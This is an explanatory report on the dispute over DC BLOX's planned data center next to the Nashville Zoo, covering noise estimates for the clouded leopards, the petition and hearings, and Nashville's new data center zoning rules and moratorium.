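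DC BLOX could probably meet the 65 dB(A) limit, judging by its plans for a much larger data center in Indianapolis, where it set the same target. The 78 MW Indianapolis design has 56 generators and 89 chillers, and each chiller has a sound power of 100 dB(A). In the *Acoustic Letter of Opinion* (2026), consultants at Epsilon Associates estimated 61 to 72 dB(A) at the boundary, after a rough allowance for the spacing of the equipment and the shielding from buildings and walls. They thought the company could remove the excess of up to 7 decibels.

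Scaling that design down to 10 MW gives about 11 chillers. If all of them ran at full load 100 feet from the property line with nothing in between, the noise level at the line would be about 73 dB(A). DC BLOX would need to reduce that by 8 decibels, which screening walls and quieter fans could realistically do. The actual noise level could differ considerably because the company had not chosen a cooling system for Nashville.

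The generators would be harder to keep under the limit. In the Indianapolis design, each produces 85 dB(A) at 7 meters, or about 72 dB(A) at 100 feet. A single generator on its monthly test could exceed 65 dB(A) at the property line unless a wall or building blocked the sound. The Nashville offer does not exempt generators or explicitly include them. In Indianapolis, the company's detailed study is supposed to cover normal and emergency operation.

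Neither side appears to have published an acoustic study of the Nashville site. In its July 7 press release, DC BLOX offered to pay an outside specialist for a study "tailored specifically to the zoo's unique animal populations". The zoo's board later rejected the company's memorandum of understanding. Either side could have commissioned its own study, and even a week of sound readings at the leopard facility would have informed the debate.

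### How loud it would be at the leopard enclosure

The sound level from a small source in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance from the source doubles. Between a distance r1 and a greater distance r2, the drop is 20 × log10(r2/r1) decibels.

If the cooling equipment stands 100 feet inside the property line, it is 420 feet from the breeding enclosure, which is 320 feet beyond the line. If the equipment produces exactly 65 dB(A) at the line, the level falls by 20 × log10(420/100), or about 12.5 decibels, to 52.5 dB(A) at the enclosure, around the level of a quiet conversation some way off.

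Sound from a row of fans fades more slowly with distance than sound from a single fan, because someone who walks away from one end of a long row is still fairly close to other fans. The sound spreads out more like a cylinder than a sphere. Beside an endless row, the level would fall by only 3 decibels with each doubling of distance. The rate for a real row is between that and the rate for a single fan. The table includes a row of fans facing the enclosure. The row is 260 feet long, about the length of one side of a square building with the proposed floor area.

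| Distance from equipment to property line | Single source | 260-foot row | Endless row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 feet | 47.6 dB(A) | 50.8 dB(A) | 56.3 dB(A) |
| 100 feet | 52.5 dB(A) | 53.9 dB(A) | 58.8 dB(A) |
| 150 feet | 55.1 dB(A) | 55.8 dB(A) | 60.0 dB(A) |

In this table, the level at the enclosure is higher when the equipment is farther from the zoo, because every row is calculated from 65 dB(A) at the line. Equipment farther back would have to be louder to reach that level, and its sound would fade less over the next 320 feet. If DC BLOX moved the same equipment back, the enclosure would get quieter.

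These figures assume flat, open ground and a direct path to the enclosure. Soil, buildings and the walls of the leopards' dens would lower the noise level. On still, clear nights, warm air above cool air can bend sound back toward the ground and raise the noise level.

The promised concrete walls would reduce noise most just behind them and less farther away. A meter just behind a wall could therefore read 65 dB(A) while the level at the enclosure was higher than the simple formula predicts. Trees and shrubs would screen the view more than they would reduce the noise, unless planted in a very deep belt.

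### The claim of no perceivable added sound

DC BLOX claims on its website that "we will not add perceivable incremental sound at the property line", reasoning that 65 dB(A) is within the general range of sound already in the area.

If the background is 65 dB(A) and the data center adds another 65, the total is 68, because two equal sounds together are 3 decibels louder than either alone. A change of 3 decibels is about the smallest that most people notice in everyday conditions, so the company's claim is borderline at that background level and fails at quieter ones. The table shows the increase at the property line, where the data center contributes 65 dB(A), and at the leopard enclosure, where it contributes 54.

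| Existing background | Increase at the property line | Increase at the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 65 dB(A) | 3.0 dB | 0.3 dB |
| 60 dB(A) | 6.2 dB | 1.0 dB |
| 55 dB(A) | 10.4 dB | 2.5 dB |
| 50 dB(A) | 15.1 dB | 5.5 dB |
| 45 dB(A) | 20.0 dB | 9.5 dB |

The leopards might hardly notice a difference during the day, when there is noise from traffic and visitors. At 3 a.m. the background could easily be 45 or 50 dB(A), and the data center would be the loudest thing they could hear. The company's claim could still be true if its equipment ran well below the 65 dB(A) limit, but it has promised only to stay within that limit.

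Compliance is also hard to measure. In Prince William County, Virginia, the acoustic consultant Nelson found that a single spot reading could not separate data center noise from traffic (*Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, 2025). A useful contract for Nashville would have to require long recordings, particularly at night, and some readings with the data center's equipment switched off or turned down.

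### What dB(A) leaves out

The "A" in dB(A) refers to a filter that approximates human hearing. People hear low-pitched sounds poorly, so the filter subtracts about 26 decibels from a sound at 63 hertz (Hz, vibrations per second) and 17 decibels at 120 Hz, the usual hum of an American electrical transformer. It subtracts nothing at 1,000 Hz. A pure 120 Hz hum that reads 54 dB(A) has an unfiltered sound pressure level of about 71 decibels.

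For this reason, a site can meet a dB(A) limit and still produce a strong hum. Low sounds also pass over and through walls more easily than high ones, so a wall that blocks the hiss of the fans may leave the hum. In Virginia, Nelson recorded very high levels at 90 Hz, above the local limit, between about 3 and 7 a.m. The dB(A) filter takes about 21 decibels off sounds at that frequency. A limit for each frequency band would address this, but DC BLOX has offered only the single figure.

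The dB(A) filter may suit cats' hearing better at low frequencies than at high ones. Domestic cats don't seem to hear low sounds much better than people do, but they can hear sounds up to about 85,000 Hz, while people stop at around 20,000 Hz. A dB(A) meter largely filters out sounds above the human range, so electronics could make a whine that is loud to a cat without affecting the reading. Clouded leopards probably hear high sounds well too, though their exact range may differ.

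Air absorbs very high-pitched sound within a few hundred feet, so most of that whine would not reach the leopards. The low-frequency hum that neighbors of data centers complain about would carry much farther. It is therefore a bigger concern here than the sounds that cats can hear and people cannot.

### Lighting and construction

Many animals use the length of the day to time sleep and breeding. In a June statement, the zoo warned that bright security lights could disrupt these rhythms. DC BLOX replied that it would use shielded, downward-pointing lamps only around the building and parking area, and that the site would be darker than it is now.

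Nashville's code already requires most of this. Under Metro Nashville's *Environmental and Operational Performance Standards*, new commercial buildings must use warm white lamps, at or below 3,000 kelvins, and shield them so that nearly all direct light stays on the property. The total light allowed depends partly on the paved area, so a site with less parking is allowed less light. The company's claim that the site would be darker is plausible, because these rules apply only to new construction and the existing offices date from the mid-1980s.

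Businesses must switch off half their outdoor lights or dim them outside business hours, but each business sets its own hours, and the rule exempts lighting needed for safety or security. A data center that operates around the clock could therefore keep all its outdoor lights on. Even so, shielded lamps more than 300 feet away, behind a wall, look like a smaller risk to the leopards than noise does.

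Construction would probably be louder than the finished building. A machine for breaking concrete can produce about 90 dB(A) at 50 feet, or roughly 71 to 72 dB(A) at 420 feet. The noise would also come in bursts, which animals find harder to get used to than a steady hum. Trice told Schiavo that prolonged construction noise would harm the animals' health.

Metro's performance standards exempt temporary construction and grading, and any demolition needed for a development. DC BLOX has promised to work with contractors to minimize disruption, but it has not offered a decibel limit for construction or a pause for the leopards' breeding or births. Such a pause would cost the company fairly little. But the education center that the zoo wanted on the same land would also have required construction, as will the zoo's own Indonesia exhibit.

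### The Endangered Species Act argument

In their letter, the two conservation groups also argued that the noise could violate federal law. The Endangered Species Act prohibits the unauthorized "take" of an endangered animal, which includes harassing it. Harassment is a deliberate or careless act or omission that makes injury likely by annoying an animal enough to significantly disrupt normal behavior such as breeding, feeding or sheltering.

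The law covers captive animals, and the groups cited a 2017 federal appeals court decision about captive grizzly bears. They argued that a constant mechanical drone could count as harassment if it significantly disrupted the clouded leopards. They made a separate argument about the wild Nashville crayfish. The groups urged DC BLOX to study the effects before starting work and to get a permit if it needed one. Such a permit allows a project to cause some incidental harm if the developer reduces that harm as far as practicable.

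Applying this to a noisy neighbor of a zoo would be a less familiar use of the law. For noise, the groups cite cases about off-road vehicles near Florida panthers and vibrations near San Joaquin kit foxes, but both involved government assessments of effects on wild animals. The letter's argument is also based on a 50 MW campus, so it would be weaker against a single 10 MW building with a binding sound limit.

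The lack of data that weakens the zoo's scientific case would also hurt a lawsuit. The groups would need evidence that this data center's noise was likely to injure the clouded leopards by disrupting their behavior, not just that the species is sensitive. That evidence would be difficult to get before the building existed, unless an acoustic study predicted high noise levels at the enclosure. The Center for Biological Diversity added light to its concerns in a press release, *Letter Urges Reconsideration of Proposed Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026), and wrote that it was "prepared to take legal action".

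## The petition, the hearings and the coalition behind the zoo

About three weeks into the campaign, when the two conservation groups wrote to DC BLOX on June 25, more than half a million people had signed the zoo's petition.

### From a news article to half a million signatures

In Nashville Scene's *Zoo, Mayor's Office Say DC BLOX Failed to Engage Before Backlash*, Leah Trice said the zoo learned of the project from a news article on May 20, like everyone else. According to a mayoral spokesperson, the mayor's economic development staff had advised DC BLOX in February to talk to the zoo and the district's council member. The company did not meet zoo officials before the announcement. A week before the article appeared, DC BLOX's chief executive, Jeff Uphues, had told a podcast that communities respond to the company because it is "transparent from the beginning".

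The zoo created its petition on Change.org on June 3. *Nashville rises in opposition to proposed data center next to city zoo* (Bender, 2026) gives the date as June 5, but by that day the petition already had more than 180,000 signatures and 25,000 Facebook shares, according to an NBC News report that Currier reposted on an ethics blog. Courtney Johnston, the area's council member, said worried residents were inundating her with messages.

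A few days later, on June 9, the television station WSMV reported on nearly 350 pages of permit filings it had obtained. They showed that DC BLOX planned a second building across the parking lot from the first, with three stories, 202,000 square feet and 40 MW. (The zoo later gave 202,000 square feet as the size of the whole facility, probably by mistake.) In *Data Centers & Planning Commission*, Flynn (2026) accused the company of misleading the public about the project's size. DC BLOX had not strictly hidden the plans, since they were in public files, but few residents read permit files.

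The petition already had nearly 300,000 signatures the day before WSMV's report, so the permits did not start the campaign. National coverage had also begun by then, including ABC News' *More than 227,000 sign petition opposing data center next to zoo* (2026). The filings gave opponents a reason to distrust the company as well as dislike the location.

The table lists published signature counts. The last column gives the average number of new signatures per day since the previous count, starting from June 3.

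| Date | Signatures | New signatures per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 180,000 | 90,000 | Currier |
| June 6 | 227,000 | 47,000 | ABC News |
| June 8 | 300,000 | 37,000 | The Next Web |
| June 10 | 375,000 | 38,000 | Hale |
| June 17 | 460,000 | 12,000 | Bender |
| About June 25 | 523,000 | 8,000 | Nashville Scene |
| June 29 | 533,700 | 3,000 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The country singer Brad Paisley, who lives in the Nashville area, posted a video on June 6 urging his followers to sign the petition. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits him with a surge in signatures, as does the Washington Examiner's *Nashville Zoo petition against data center sets off wave of regulatory momentum* (2026). The signature counts suggest he had a smaller effect, because the petition grew fastest in the days before the video, though he may well have kept it from slowing down sooner. He posted a second video in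 late June, when growth was already slowing.

Anyone with an email address can sign a Change.org petition, wherever they live. The number of signers equals roughly three-quarters of Davidson County's population, which is a little over 700,000 including children, so many signers must live elsewhere and the total can't measure opinion in Nashville. Some of those outside the county still had a stake, since the zoo draws 1.4 million visits a year, about twice the county's population.

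Signing a petition also takes little effort, and it isn't clear what the signers agreed on. The zoo asked them to help stop one building, but it opened the petition by warning that AI data centers were going up "at an alarming pace" and went on to discuss power grids, water and public health nationwide. Someone could have signed because they disliked AI, without knowing anything about the zoo's clouded leopards.

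### Who joined, and what they wanted

The zoo's leaders had the narrowest aim. "We're not against data centers; we're just against it here," Rick Schwartz told Bragg. He knew of no other accredited zoo that had publicly fought a data center just outside its boundary.

Drew Small, a south Nashville resident, started a group called No New Data Centers and handed out flyers in early June. He told NewsChannel 5 that he worried about children's development. He also said he was encouraged because more than half of the data centers proposed in 2026 had failed, but he gave no source for that figure. NewsChannel 5 reported that neighbors rallied against the project in the days before the July 7 council hearing.

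The conservation groups' letter was about wildlife near the site. Laurel Jobe, a Nashville native and an attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that residents had already "chosen to protect their neighbors, humans and animals alike".

Among the musicians, only Paisley campaigned at any length. Sheryl Crow and Brandon Lake commented on Paisley's Instagram post that they would sign the petition, and Jack White and Morgane Stapleton left supportive comments, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Paisley's wife, Kimberly Williams-Paisley, used to sit on the zoo's board.

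In his second video, Paisley tied the project to his dislike of AI, which he said takes artists' work without permission and puts musicians out of a job. He thought the developers were treating Nashville the same way. DC BLOX replied that buildings like this one let artists "distribute and stream their music globally". That is true, and it is a reason to build data centers, but not to build one beside a zoo. Paisley had made a weaker argument in his first video, where he said the company didn't have the power or the water. DC BLOX had an agreement with the power utility for the first building and planned to use very little water for cooling.

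Council members disagreed mostly about method. Rollin Horton told colleagues on June 9 that Johnston's moratorium was unnecessary because his own bill to regulate data centers was moving quickly. Delishia Porterfield agreed and also feared that a moratorium would expose Metro to lawsuits. The moratorium passed its first reading 26–1, with Porterfield casting the only vote against it. DC BLOX did sue over the moratorium in August.

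The two bills had rather different supporters at first. According to Flynn's lists, 13 other members sponsored Johnston's first version of the moratorium, and only five of them were also early co-sponsors of Horton's rules. Nashville Scene (2026) reports that Horton's rules had 27 co-sponsors by July 7.

Flynn, an activist who supported both bills, advised against asking for a complete ban. Based on her experience at the Tennessee legislature, she expected the state to set the rules itself if Nashville tried a ban. That gave people who wanted no data centers at all a practical reason to settle for strict limits.

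### The other data center, at Fisk University

Many people at the hearings had come about a different project, a $400 million building planned by Fisk University, a historically Black university in North Nashville. The building would have 70,000 square feet of data center and 30,000 of academic space. Its data center would have almost the same floor area as DC BLOX's first building but, at 30 MW, three times the power. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo supporters, Fisk students and neighbors push back* covered the two groups of opponents together.

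The DC BLOX data center drew more attention than the Fisk project. When the zoo's petition had 413,233 signatures, the one against the Fisk project had 12,405. Winston Wright, the Fisk alumnus who started the smaller petition, told the council on July 7 that Nashville seemed to care more about animals than about North Nashville's residents. He said many of those residents already lived with the harm done by Interstate 40.

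The zoo had a far larger audience and a country star to promote its petition, so the gap in signatures doesn't prove Wright's point. But the complaint has merit, because the people in the dormitory beside the Fisk site would live with the noise and exhaust, including at night, when zoo visitors have gone home.

Mayor Freddie O'Connell treated the two projects differently. He said that Fisk, unlike DC BLOX, supported the new zoning rules and had shown interest in working with the community. Flynn opposed a data center in that neighborhood, but she warned against holding a poorer, mostly Black institution to a higher standard than Vanderbilt University, which she said had opened a data center on its campus in 2003 and faced few questions.

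### The June 11 hearing

On June 11 the Planning Commission held the city's first public hearing on Horton's rules. The line of people waiting to speak wrapped around the building. Horton called the turnout the largest in the commission's history, NewsChannel 5 reported.

Reports differ on how many people spoke. Hauser reported over 100, the Washington Examiner reported more than 150, and Flynn counted 148 people waiting to speak in favor of the rules. Podsiedlik wrote in *Crossing Wires* that the meeting lasted about six hours, including three and a half hours of public comment. At two minutes each, 105 people could speak in that time, so "over 100" is the safest figure unless many speakers stopped early.

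Their reasons varied. Joy Henningsen, a physician, worried about carbon emissions, noise, light and electronic waste, and ended with a Dr. Seuss-style rhyme about not wanting data centers anywhere. A ten-year-old named Wilder said he didn't like humming and buzzing in his ears and doubted that animals would. WPLN News (2026) reported that Hani Latif, a musician and camera operator, told the commission that AI had hurt both his trades and that he visited the zoo every year on his birthday. Graham Gerdeman, a wildlife photographer, thought the industry was mostly a way "for the rich to get richer".

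An engineer who builds server racks for AI said that waterless cooling uses more electricity than liquid cooling and needs more loud equipment outdoors. DC BLOX was promising to save water and keep the noise down, but using waterless cooling to save water makes the noise harder to limit.

At least one speaker's suggestion seems to have ended up in the bill. The speaker argued that people in jail, like caged animals, can't move away from noise and should get the same protection. A commissioner agreed that the rules should cover jails, and by July 7 the list of places that data centers had to keep away from included prisons.

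The only person who spoke against the rules was Doug Sloan, a lawyer for DC BLOX and a former Metro planning director. (Flynn identified the speaker as the company's chief revenue officer, but NewsChannel 5 and Podsiedlik name Sloan.) The zoo's land use attorney was also a former Metro official, having run its codes department.

Sloan said that DC BLOX would accept measurable standards for water, noise and lighting. The company objected to a law that treated all data centers alike instead of regulating "their actual impacts". That principle is sensible and would suit a company confident of meeting a noise limit, but it did not fully address the zoo's complaint that nobody knew what limit would be safe for its animals.

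The crowd booed Sloan, but the commissioners were more cautious. Leah Dundon, who represents the mayor on the commission, asked whether any land in the county would meet the proposed requirements or whether the bill amounted to a ban. Another commissioner, Farr, had never seen the commission face something so significant with so little time. The commissioners put off their decision for two weeks.

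### June 25 and July 7

The commission met again on June 25 and recommended both the rules and the moratorium to the council. Sloan told the members that fear, "not facts", was behind the legislation, and that DC BLOX already had its permits, though public records appeared to show that Metro had not approved them, according to NewsChannel 5.

The zoo followed with a long written rebuttal that listed disputes over DC BLOX projects in Indianapolis and Virginia, a fair response to the company's claim that it had never had issues with its neighbors. The zoo's argument about harm to animals was weaker and less carefully supported. It cited a Texas rancher who reported no live births among his cattle since a data center opened near his farm. Small had talked about farmers' herds in early June, and Schwartz told the council on July 7 that constant noise had already caused stillborn calves and lower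 milk production in rural areas. One rancher's account can't rule out disease, heat or bad feed as the cause.

The council's own hearing on July 7 drew an even larger crowd. NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council advances data center restrictions as DC BLOX clashes with Nashville* reported that 245 people signed up to speak and more than 200 did. Nashville Scene counted nearly 180 speakers. The lower count is more plausible because the meeting lasted seven hours, ending at about 2 a.m. That is enough time for at most 210 two-minute speeches, and the council also had other business.

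Speakers included five-year-olds, high school students and Fisk alumni. Many thought the bill was too weak. Some wanted to ban data centers from the county, some wanted an indefinite moratorium, and others asked for greater distances or a requirement to run on renewable energy. "We don't want half measures," one speaker said. Nobody spoke against the bill, and the council advanced it unanimously.

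The hearings are better evidence of local feeling than the petition, since people had to go to Nashville and wait for hours. But the people who attended still weren't a representative sample of the city, because a hearing attracts people who expect to lose something. Those who might gain a little, such as taxpayers elsewhere in the county, have less reason to sit through seven hours of testimony. Anyone who partly agreed with Sloan had also seen how the crowd treated him in June, which may have discouraged them from speaking.

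### The company's complaint, and the threats

DC BLOX said in a statement quoted by Nashville Scene that many of the public concerns "misrepresent the potential impacts" on the animals and the community. In early July, the company complained of continuing "misinformation".

Opponents and headlines had exaggerated the project's size and its demands on power and water. Costa Samaras, who directs an energy institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bragg that the project was smaller than many of the data centers in the news and would probably use about as much water as other large facilities, such as hospitals. But Samaras also thought it was reasonable to scrutinize the noise and the diesel generators.

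The company's statements made the complaint less persuasive. In June it told NewsChannel 5 that it had bought the land, though the sale was not due to close until July 6. Its lawyer's claim about the permits also looked doubtful. People who had just learned about the second building from a television station were unlikely to give DC BLOX the benefit of the doubt.

DC BLOX's strongest argument concerned a landowner's rights. Its chief revenue officer told the New York Times that the city had already set the area aside for industrial use, and a buyer who follows the existing zoning normally expects to be able to build. Hardly anyone else argued this publicly. Council member Joy Styles, who was running for mayor, came closest when she called O'Connell's plan to take the land a "knee-jerk reaction" that would guarantee lawsuits. But Styles had sponsored Johnston's moratorium, so she objected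 to the mayor's method, not to stopping the project.

Some opponents made threats. At the June 11 hearing, Sloan told the commission that his clients were "receiving death threats from people like this". Trice told the Nashville Post that MarketStreet Enterprises, the firm selling the land, had also received threats. Nothing in the public accounts connects the people who made them to the zoo or to the speakers at the hearing, and Sloan's "people like this" was unfair to a crowd that included children. The zoo condemned the threats, and Trice wrote that threatening people on either side, or their families, was unacceptable and only drew attention away from the zoo's goal.

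### Republicans and Democrats

Nashville elects its council without party labels, so the 26–1 and unanimous votes don't by themselves show bipartisan agreement. But Johnston, who ran for Congress as a Republican in 2024, and O'Connell, a Democrat, fought the project together. Bender, writing for the left-wing outlet People's World, reported that the school board and Vice Mayor Angie Henderson also supported the zoo's petition.

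Senator Marsha Blackburn, an ally of President Trump who was running for governor, was the most prominent Republican to criticize the site. She told reporters that the state had to be "thoughtful" about where data centers go, and called the zoo an educational resource and "an important economic engine", according to the Washington Examiner. Beacon Center's *August 2026 Beacon Poll Results* (2026), based on a survey of 1,200 Tennessee voters, showed her leading the Democrat Jerri Green 55% to 34% among likely voters.

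Blackburn, Bender and Flynn all opposed building a data center next to the zoo, but they agreed on little else and seem unlikely to have agreed on a broader data center law. Blackburn expected data centers to be "a good and important part" of Tennessee's growth. Bender reported fears that they would serve surveillance and war planning, and Flynn saw them as another tool for watching citizens.

A similar alliance formed in the village of Murdock, Nebraska, where conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sided against labor leaders, Fortune (2026) reported. In Nashville, by contrast, no union or business group spoke against the rules at the July 7 hearing.

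Opposing the project was probably safe for politicians of either party. In a national Gallup poll in May, cited by Nashville Scene, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. Neither party has close to 70% of the public, so a majority that large must include many people from both. Tennesseans may differ from the country as a whole.

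## The city's new data center rules and the permit moratorium

The new rules passed quickly, with almost nobody in Nashville speaking against them. The Metro Council first voted on Rollin Horton's bill on June 2 and gave it final approval on July 21.

The old code had no category for data centers, so it set no minimum distance between them and homes and required no proof that the utility could power them. According to the Metro Planning Commission's *Staff Reports* (2026), the code could not effectively distinguish a small server room from a mid-sized commercial data center or a very large one.

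### Three bills and their votes

Horton's main bill, BL2026-1391, created the zoning rules. His companion bill, BL2026-1392, authorized the parts that restrict building materials. Courtney Johnston's bill, BL2026-1448, imposed the moratorium.

| Bill | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BL2026-1391, zoning rules | June 2, voice vote | July 7, unanimous | July 21, unanimous |
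| BL2026-1392, building materials | June 2, voice vote | July 7, voice vote | July 21, passed |
| BL2026-1448, moratorium | June 9, 26–1 | July 7, passed | July 21, unanimous |

The dates for the companion bill come from The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1392* (2026), part of the local newsletter's record of council votes. Nashville Scene reported that the final votes on the other two were unanimous. The council had little left to debate by July 21. The Pamphleteer's *Metropolitan Council* (2026) lists 20 minutes of debate that night on the zoning rules and five on the moratorium.

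The Planning Commission also sped up its review of the bill. It normally waits four weeks after a public hearing before making a recommendation on a change to the zoning code, but it suspended that rule and took two weeks so that the council would have its recommendation before July 7. Its staff used the two weeks to consult the power and water utilities and Metro's lawyers, then rewrote much of the bill.

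### Size classes and distances

The staff's June 25 version of the bill gives exact limits. The council amended the bill again before passing it, so some details may have changed, but Nashville Scene reports that the final law has much the same size classes and the same noise limits and closed-loop cooling requirement.

The June text defines a data center as a room, building or facility used mainly to house and run computer systems and their supporting equipment. A server room of less than 500 square feet that serves the rest of its building does not count. All other data centers fall into one of five classes.

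| Class | Area, square feet | Power | Where the rules allow it | Distance from a zoo or home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Up to 5,000 | Up to 1 MW | Inside a building with another main use, in many commercial, office and industrial districts | None |
| Small | Up to 20,000 | Up to 5 MW | Industrial districts and some commercial and downtown ones | 100 feet |
| Medium | 20,000 to 100,000 | 5 to 20 MW | The three industrial districts | 500 feet |
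| Large | 100,000 to 500,000 | 20 to 100 MW | Two of the three industrial districts, with special approval | Half a mile |
| Campus | Over 500,000 | Over 100 MW | Nowhere in the county | – |

The same distances apply to schools, daycares, religious institutions, parks, jails and other data centers. Medium and large data centers must also be at least half a mile from the "All-Access Corridors", the main streets that Nashville has chosen for better public transit.

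Horton's original draft banned the largest data centers and required special approval for large ones, and the final law kept both rules. To get that approval, called a special exception, a developer must apply to the Board of Zoning Appeals, which holds a public hearing. The staff also fixed a small gap between the draft's size classes. The draft had defined medium data centers as 20,000 to 99,000 square feet and large ones as 100,000 to 499,000, so a building of 99,500 square feet would have belonged to neither.

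The rules for measuring a data center's area and power matter as much as the limits. The area includes every floor and outdoor equipment on the property, such as substations. The power figure is the highest one given in any of several sources, including the developer's request to the utility, its building plans and its marketing. A developer must count all planned phases together, so it cannot get a large project approved as a series of small ones.

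The rules measure distance in a straight line between the edges of the two parcels, so moving a building to the far side of its site doesn't change the measured distance.

Half a mile is unusually far. In other cities in the Southeast and Southwest, the staff found typical distances of 100 to 600 feet from homes, schools and parks. The longest they found in Tennessee was 1,500 feet, in Jonesborough. They kept Horton's half mile for large data centers but planned to study it further.

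Noise alone would not justify that distance. A data center with its equipment 100 feet inside its property line might just meet the nighttime limit of 55 decibels at that line. Treated as a single source, it would then produce about 39 decibels 500 feet beyond the line and about 26 at half a mile, which is quieter than most city backgrounds. Sound from a large data center's many fans would fade more slowly, but 500 feet would still provide much of the noise reduction.

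The half-mile requirement also rules out a great deal of land, since even a tiny parcel would need about 500 acres around it with no homes, schools, churches or parks. A planning commissioner asked in June whether the bill amounted to a ban, which was a reasonable question about the large class. The medium class is more realistic, since a 10-acre square site would need only about 58 acres, including the site itself.

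The new limits do not force existing data centers to close. The staff counted nine operating in Davidson County, plus one under construction and two planned, using a public directory that omits companies' private facilities. Some may not meet the new rules, but their owners can keep running and expanding them under the standards that applied when they opened.

### Rules for running a data center

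Every data center must use closed-loop cooling. The June definition excludes evaporative cooling but allows air cooling that uses no water.

The noise limits at the property line are 65 decibels by day and 55 from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The June text gives them in decibels without specifying dB(A), the measure DC BLOX uses. Metro may have meant dB(A), as many noise rules do, but an unweighted limit would restrict a low hum much more effectively because dB(A) gives less weight to low frequencies.

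Applicants must also submit a study that measures the existing background noise and explains how they will stay within the limits. Based on what comparable cities do, the staff expected the noise limits to protect wildlife as well as people, but those cities' practices don't show whether the limits would protect clouded leopards.

Backup generators must meet the federal Tier 4 emission standards and stand behind a sound wall. Operators can test them for up to 10 hours a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The June text limited generators to backup and emergencies, but also seemed to let medium and large data centers run them for 72 hours at a time outside emergencies. In July the council restricted fossil fuel generation to a defined emergency event, according to WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers*. The generators could presumably still run throughout a power cut like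 the three-day one in February.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had also asked for a 25 MW cap on backup fossil fuel generation, so that nobody could use the emergency rule to run a private power plant. That cap would have been too high to affect DC BLOX's first building.

Before Metro approves a zoning permit, the developer must provide a letter from Nashville Electric Service (NES) stating that NES has reviewed the project, has or will have the capacity to supply it, and has agreed to do so once the developer pays the charges. The water and sewer utility must also confirm its capacity. Metro asks for letters instead of mapping suitable land in advance because the utilities can't judge a particular parcel without a long study, which the applicant pays for.

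A data center must get at least 15% of its power from renewable sources, up from 10% in Horton's draft. Under the June text, these sources can be on or off the site but must add to what the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) already has. A 10 MW building running at full power would need about 13,100 megawatt-hours of renewable energy a year. That would take about 7.5 MW of solar panels if they produce a fifth of their capacity on average, and the panels would probably cover more land than the whole DC BLOX site.

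Council member Clay Capp added a local definition of renewable energy in July. He told WPLN that the city needed its own because Tennessee had legally defined one fossil fuel as renewable the year before. Other July amendments require emergency response plans, reports on water and power use, and notices to nearby owners and renters when a developer proposes a data center.

### How the DC BLOX plan compares

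DC BLOX's first building, at 69,200 square feet and 10 or 15 MW, appears to fall in the medium class. Adding the substation of about 72,000 square feet in the company's permit filings would bring the total to about 141,000 square feet and make the project large. The planned 50 MW campus would also be large. Even a smaller project might be classified as large if Metro counted the company's older request to NES for up to 100 MW, the upper limit of the large class.

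The table compares the plan with the main requirements in the June 25 text.

| Requirement | DC BLOX's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 500,000 square feet or 100 MW | At most about 402,000 square feet and 50 MW, with both buildings and the substation | Meets it |
| A district that allows the size class | Industrial Warehouse District | Meets it if medium, fails if large |
| 500 feet from a zoo if medium, half a mile if large | Shares a boundary with the zoo | Fails |
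| 500 feet from homes if medium, half a mile if large | At least one family lives within half a mile | Fails if large, unclear if medium |
| 65 decibels by day, 55 at night | Offers 65 dB(A) at all hours | Offer falls short at night |
| Closed-loop cooling | Closed loop or air cooling | Meets it |
| Tier 4 generators with limited testing | Exhaust treatment and brief monthly tests | Probably meets it |
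| Confirmation of supply from NES | Agreement for 15 MW | Probably meets it for the first building |
| 15% renewable power | Would need a new supply | Unclear |

The family in the table is Will Thomsen's. He worried about diesel fumes where his five-year-old rides a bike, Montesinos reports in *Metro Council passes data center restrictions, moratorium amid Nashville Zoo concerns*.

The decisive problem is that the site is too close to the zoo, and shrinking the project would not fix that. Even a small data center must have a parcel at least 100 feet from the zoo's, and these two parcels touch. On the site as it stands, DC BLOX could put only an accessory data center, which must be in a building with another main use and is limited to 1 MW, a tenth of what the company wants.

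DC BLOX might try to divide the land, which would be about 1,000 feet on each side if it were roughly square. The company could use the half nearest the zoo for offices or storage and put a medium data center on the other half. The June text prohibits splitting a project to get into a lower size class, but it does not clearly prohibit splitting land to put distance between a data center and the zoo. The company would still have to keep the total area under 100,000 square feet, probably by shrinking or dropping the substation, and satisfy the other distance rules. Metro would surely resist this.

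Meeting the noise limit is a more ordinary engineering problem. If the noise at the property line is 73 dB(A), as roughly estimated, DC BLOX would need to cut it by 18 decibels at night, rather than the 8 needed to meet its own offer. The larger cut is probably possible but would cost more.

All this assumes the new rules apply to the project, a question the Board of Zoning Appeals did not decide until December (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*).

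### The moratorium and its dates

Tennessee law requires a moratorium to be passed as an ordinance that the planning commission has reviewed and the local legislature has approved, according to an executive order that Metro Nashville published, so a mayor can't order one alone. Johnston first proposed a 90-day pause, Axios reported. The version that passed its first reading on June 9 would instead last until November 1 or until Horton's two bills took effect, whichever came first. Another bill with almost the same title appeared that day, and its sponsors withdrew it a week later, according to The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1438* (2026).

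The council passed all three bills on July 21. The "whichever came first" clause would have ended the moratorium within days, because Horton's rules were due to take effect as soon as Metro published a notice, within five days. At the same meeting, the council amended the moratorium to run until December 1.

This also changed the moratorium's purpose. In June, it was meant to stop developers from getting permits before Nashville had any rules. In July, Johnston told WPLN that the extra months would give the city time for "refining this policy", especially on the environment.

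The moratorium lasted a little over four months (133 days from the vote), but Focal News called it a "six-month pause" on the day it ended. The mistake may come from counting from June 2, when Johnston first tried to bring a moratorium before the council. That attempt failed, and Metro could legally keep processing permits for another seven weeks.

While the moratorium lasted, Metro's codes and water departments could not accept, process, approve or issue zoning, building or grading permits for any data center in the county. The June text covered all five size classes, and staff warned it might affect businesses that wanted a modest data center for their own use. Several other places were adopting moratoriums around the same time, including Birmingham, Alabama, and DeKalb County, Georgia.

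The zoo said the moratorium also blocked DC BLOX's permits to demolish the old offices. The June text does not list demolition permits separately, so the zoo's claim depends on whether Metro treats them as building permits.

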